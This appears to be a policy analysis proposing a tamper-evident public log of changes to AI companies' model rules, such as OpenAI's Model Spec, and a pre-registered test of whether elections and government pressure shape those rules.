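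A company may publish a release note later than the date on it. *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection by Releasebot, gives both the date on each note and the date Releasebot first saw it. For the October 2026 Spec revision, those dates are 29 October and 6 November, before and after the midterms. OpenAI may have posted the note late, or Releasebot may have missed it at first. OpenAI's separate announcement is also dated 29 October, so any delay probably affected only the note.

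### How much a date can prove

OpenAI revised its Model Spec seven times in the 904 days from 8 May 2024 to 29 October 2026. If revisions arrive at random, the chance that at least one falls in a given period of w days is:

P = 1 − e^(−7 × w/904)

For 30 days, this gives 21 percent. The calculation ends on the day of a revision, which slightly overstates the rate. Extending it to 5 December 2026 lowers the figure to 20 percent.

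The full list of dates also allows a direct count that doesn't assume the revisions were randomly timed. The two closest revisions were 45 days apart, so no 30-day period contained more than one. Each revision falls in 30 different periods, so the seven account for 210 of the 912 possible periods, or 23 percent, which is close to the formula's answer. But seven revisions are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely, and they are compatible with anything from about 9 to 38 percent.

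The more political dates a researcher considers, the more likely it is that a revision will closely follow one of them. The three main dates since the first Spec are two elections and an inauguration. OpenAI had about a 50 percent chance of revising the Spec within 30 days after at least one of them, and it did so once, in February 2025. With ten separate dates, such as those of executive orders and hearings, the chance would be 90 percent.

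Update dates are almost worthless as evidence that a change of government altered the rater guidelines Apple's contractor used. At 70 updates a year, the chance of no update in the 60 days after an inauguration is about one in 100,000, so we would expect one in that period anyway.

The subject of a change, its direction and any later reversal can be much more informative. Suppose a researcher initially puts the chance that politics caused a revision at 10 percent. The table shows how four observations would change that estimate. The 21 and 29 percent figures come from OpenAI's record, in which two of seven revisions clearly changed the political passages. The other probabilities are invented.

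| Observation | Probability if politics caused the revision | Probability otherwise | Estimate after this observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It came within 30 days after an inauguration | 60% | 21% | 24% |
| It changed political rules | 90% | 29% | 50% |
| All the political changes suited the winner | 80% | 25% | 76% |
| The company reversed them under a president of the other party | 50% | 5% | 97% |

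The date alone leaves the researcher thinking that politics was probably not the cause. A reversal is the most informative of the four observations.

Multiplying the evidence this way overstates it, because the observations aren't fully independent. If customers complained that a chatbot refused conservative requests, the company's response would both change political rules and suit a Republican winner, even if no official was involved. Contrary evidence also has to count. OpenAI's February 2025 rewrite would fail the test in the third row because it also added a ban on targeted political manipulation, which didn't especially suit either party.

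### What each entry should contain

An auditable log would cover all four kinds of written rules, as well as contract terms that govern a model's behavior. The table lists the log's fields, with example entries for an invented company that stops its chatbot from ranking presidents.

| Field | What the company records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Old and new wording | Old: none. New: "Don't rank presidents. Describe the criteria historians use." |
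| Date decided | When someone with authority approved it | 3 March 2027 |
| Date deployed | When users first received it | 5 March 2027 |
| Models affected | Products and versions, and whether the change came through a prompt or training | Consumer chatbot, through the system prompt |
| Who asked | Whoever first proposed it, and who approved it | Proposed by the public policy team, approved by the head of product |
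| Government contacts | Any contact with officials on the subject in the previous 90 days | Letter from a state attorney general, 22 February; phone call, 1 March |
| Stated reason | The problem the change should solve | "Rankings are matters of opinion" |
| Test results | Answers to a fixed list of questions before and after | Refusals to rank presidents rose from 4 to 91 percent; other answers stayed the same |

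The stated reason is true, but it would look very different to someone who knew about the letter nine days earlier.

Companies need to record both the date they approve a rule and the date their models start following it. Some, like OpenAI, write rules before their models follow them, so if a log gave only the second date, a rule approved before an election could look like a response to the result.

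Old and new wording is much harder to compare after a complete rewrite than after a small edit. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec was structured so differently that thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, mostly reviewed it afresh before going back to the first version. The resulting list of changes includes one that a sentence-by-sentence comparison could easily miss. Some rules had previously stood above the chain of command, which ranks whose instructions a model follows, but the chain now contained all the other rules. A company should therefore log a rewrite rule by rule and state where each old rule went.

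The "Who asked" entry should name the person or team that first raised the idea, because the final approver's name may reveal little. The government contacts listed should include contract negotiations and any contact the company started. Otherwise the log would omit exchanges such as the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates".

The company should test a change by asking the same questions under the old and new text. If the text is a system prompt, the company can run both versions on the same model on the same day, so any consistent difference must come from the wording. It would need about 700 answers under each version, for example from 140 questions asked five times each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 10 to 15 percent.

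Changes made through training are harder to isolate, especially when several happen at once. On the day OpenAI published its October 2026 Spec, it also updated the model that free ChatGPT users get to make it less flattering. Flattery affects the results of political tests too, so a shift in answers that day might have had nothing to do with the Spec. If OpenAI had listed the affected models and tested each change separately, researchers could have told the effects apart.

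### Protecting the log from later edits

A company could publish an accurate log in 2027 and quietly rewrite it in 2029. Hashes make this easy to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash. In September 2026, OpenAI rearranged the links on its safety standards page, which altered one of 14 sentences. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a hash beginning e3ad32c8 before the change and one beginning d0074104 after it.

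Each entry in the log should include the fingerprint of the one before it:

hash(n) = SHA-256(entry n + hash(n − 1))

SHA-256 is a standard method of calculating hashes, and the plus sign means that the company joins the two pieces of text. If the company later deleted the mention of a phone call from entry 12, the hashes of entry 12 and every later entry would change.

The company could recalculate the whole chain and publish the false version as the original. It should therefore send the latest fingerprint to several outside archives every day, and they should record when they received it, so that a rewritten chain would not match their copies. This procedure proves that an entry existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the entry was true or that the log was complete.

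The same method works for confidential entries. A company could publish only the fingerprint of an entry about a Pentagon contract and show the full text to an auditor, who would recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matched. The company should first add a long string of random characters to the entry, because otherwise an outsider could guess short answers such as "White House" or "none", calculate their fingerprints and see which one matched.

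The auditor would also need evidence from outside the log:

1. Get a list of every deployed version directly from the company's software, and check that each political change has an entry.
2. Compare the entries on government contacts with emails, calendars and draft contracts, and interview the staff involved.
3. Repeat the before-and-after test with some questions that the company hasn't seen, so that it can't train its model to pass.
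4. Publish the number of confidential entries, how many followed a government contact, and any discrepancies.

For the first step, the auditor should search every update for political terms and read each match, because a random sample could easily miss an unlogged edit. If a company made 70 updates in a year and left one political edit out of the log, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have only a 29 percent chance of finding it.

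Auditors can also compare the log with outside measurements, such as those of Dai and colleagues. If refusals jumped with no corresponding log entry, auditors would know which week to investigate.

### What the law already requires

US rules require parts of such a log, but for other purposes. Vought's memo M-26-04 doesn't require a history of revisions, so a vendor can comply by supplying the current versions of its documents. The Energy Department's clause requires notice of important changes, but only to the department.

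California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't cover rules on political answers, and it doesn't require developers to disclose who asked for a change. A similar requirement for those rules would cover two fields of the log, the text and the stated reason.

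### A test registered in advance

Researchers who look for political influence after the fact can choose the dates, companies and questions that happen to show it. Registering a study in advance prevents this by requiring them to publish their predictions and methods before the results exist. To study changes around January 2027, they would have to register within weeks. They could start measuring for January 2029 in mid-2028, before anyone knows who will win.

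Each week, researchers would save the public rules of about eight companies and ask the companies' models a fixed list of questions. They would put the same questions to an open model they had downloaded and never updated. Since that model can't change, any lasting shift in its answers would indicate a fault in the study's own software or grading. People who didn't know the date or the company would then judge whether each rule change suited Republicans, Democrats or neither.

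The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | After Democrats take Congress in January 2027 | If a Democrat becomes president in January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Government pressure | Changes follow particular letters, subpoenas or hearings and repeat their terms | Companies drop language from the 2025 order once the president revokes it or makes new demands |
| Anticipation | Changes that suit Democrats begin after 3 November 2026, before any demand | They begin after the vote on 7 November 2028 and before the inauguration |
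| Commercial demand | Changes follow complaints, lost sales or a rival's move | The same, with no jump in January |
| Correction of a fault | Narrow changes follow specific failures | Earlier corrections stay in place |
| Coincidence | Changes come at the usual rate and favor neither side | The same |
| The owner's politics | Only that owner's company moves | Its rules follow the owner even when the government disagrees |

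The 2027 test is the weaker of the two. Trump will still control federal purchasing, so a company under pressure from both sides might leave its rules unchanged. If no rules change in early 2027, there could therefore be several explanations. The test can still show whether companies respond to Congress, because archives already hold public texts from before the midterms to compare against.

Researchers should also keep measuring through December 2027, when M-26-04 is due to expire. This would help separate the effect of the contract terms from the effect of the president.

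A Republican victory in 2028 would make the second test less informative, since pressure and anticipation would both predict little change. But if the new president took no interest in chatbots and companies then dropped rules they had adopted in 2025, the companies had probably been responding to Trump in particular.

Data from eight companies can reveal only a strong pattern. If each company were equally likely to move toward either party, the chance of at least seven moving toward the winning party would be 9 in 256, or 3.5 percent. That calculation treats the companies as independent, although they may copy each other. The log's entries on who proposed each change would help show which companies copied others.

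### How a log could fail

A company may record a respectable reason for a change that isn't the real one. In early 2026 Anthropic replaced firm limits in the safety policy that governs its own conduct with promises to publish risk reports and plans. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals don't hold back too. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked it to the Pentagon's pressure campaign in its headline, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* blamed competition and the growing incentive to make a profit. These accounts differed even though the new policy and Anthropic's explanation were public.

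A log would make it riskier for a company to give false reasons for changing a rule, though it wouldn't end such disputes. If the company recorded "user complaints" as its reason, an auditor could ask to see the complaints and check whether they came before the decision. The company would also have to explain why if it reversed the rule under the next president while the complaints continued.

Anticipation is harder to log, because a company that guesses what officials want has no contact with them to record. The log could include a required statement from the proposer on whether anyone had discussed how officials might react. This would reveal some cases, but not those where an employee kept the thought private. Researchers would have to infer anticipation from the direction of changes across many companies, so the advance test matters even if every company keeps an honest log.

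Logging could push decisions off the record. Once staff know that an auditor will read their emails, they may discuss sensitive requests by phone or in person. An automatic record of deployments limits the damage, because a new sentence in a system prompt is much harder to hide than a conversation. Changes to rater guidelines are easier to hide than changes to prompts, because a manager can instruct raters in a meeting without changing a document. A company that published a false entry of "no government contact" could also face a deception case, since the entry is a specific factual claim.

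The most serious objection to a public log is that it can invite pressure. It would show officials which companies give way and which sentences to attack. A new congressional majority could subpoena the log's confidential entries, much as Representative Jim Jordan asked companies in 2025 for records of their dealings with the Biden administration. To protect itself, a company might then record very little.

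It would help to release confidential entries on a fixed schedule, for example three years after each decision, whichever party is in power. Congress can already demand emails and contracts, so a log adds less exposure than it seems. A log could also protect companies by deterring officials who prefer to make their requests in private. A dated request followed by a matching edit would give plaintiffs the kind of link between government pressure and a company's decision that was missing in Murthy v. Missouri, the 2024 Supreme Court case about social media.

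Publicity won't deter every official, however. Trump signed his order against "woke AI" openly and attacked Anthropic on social media. A president who wants voters to see him discipline AI companies may welcome a log of how they responded.
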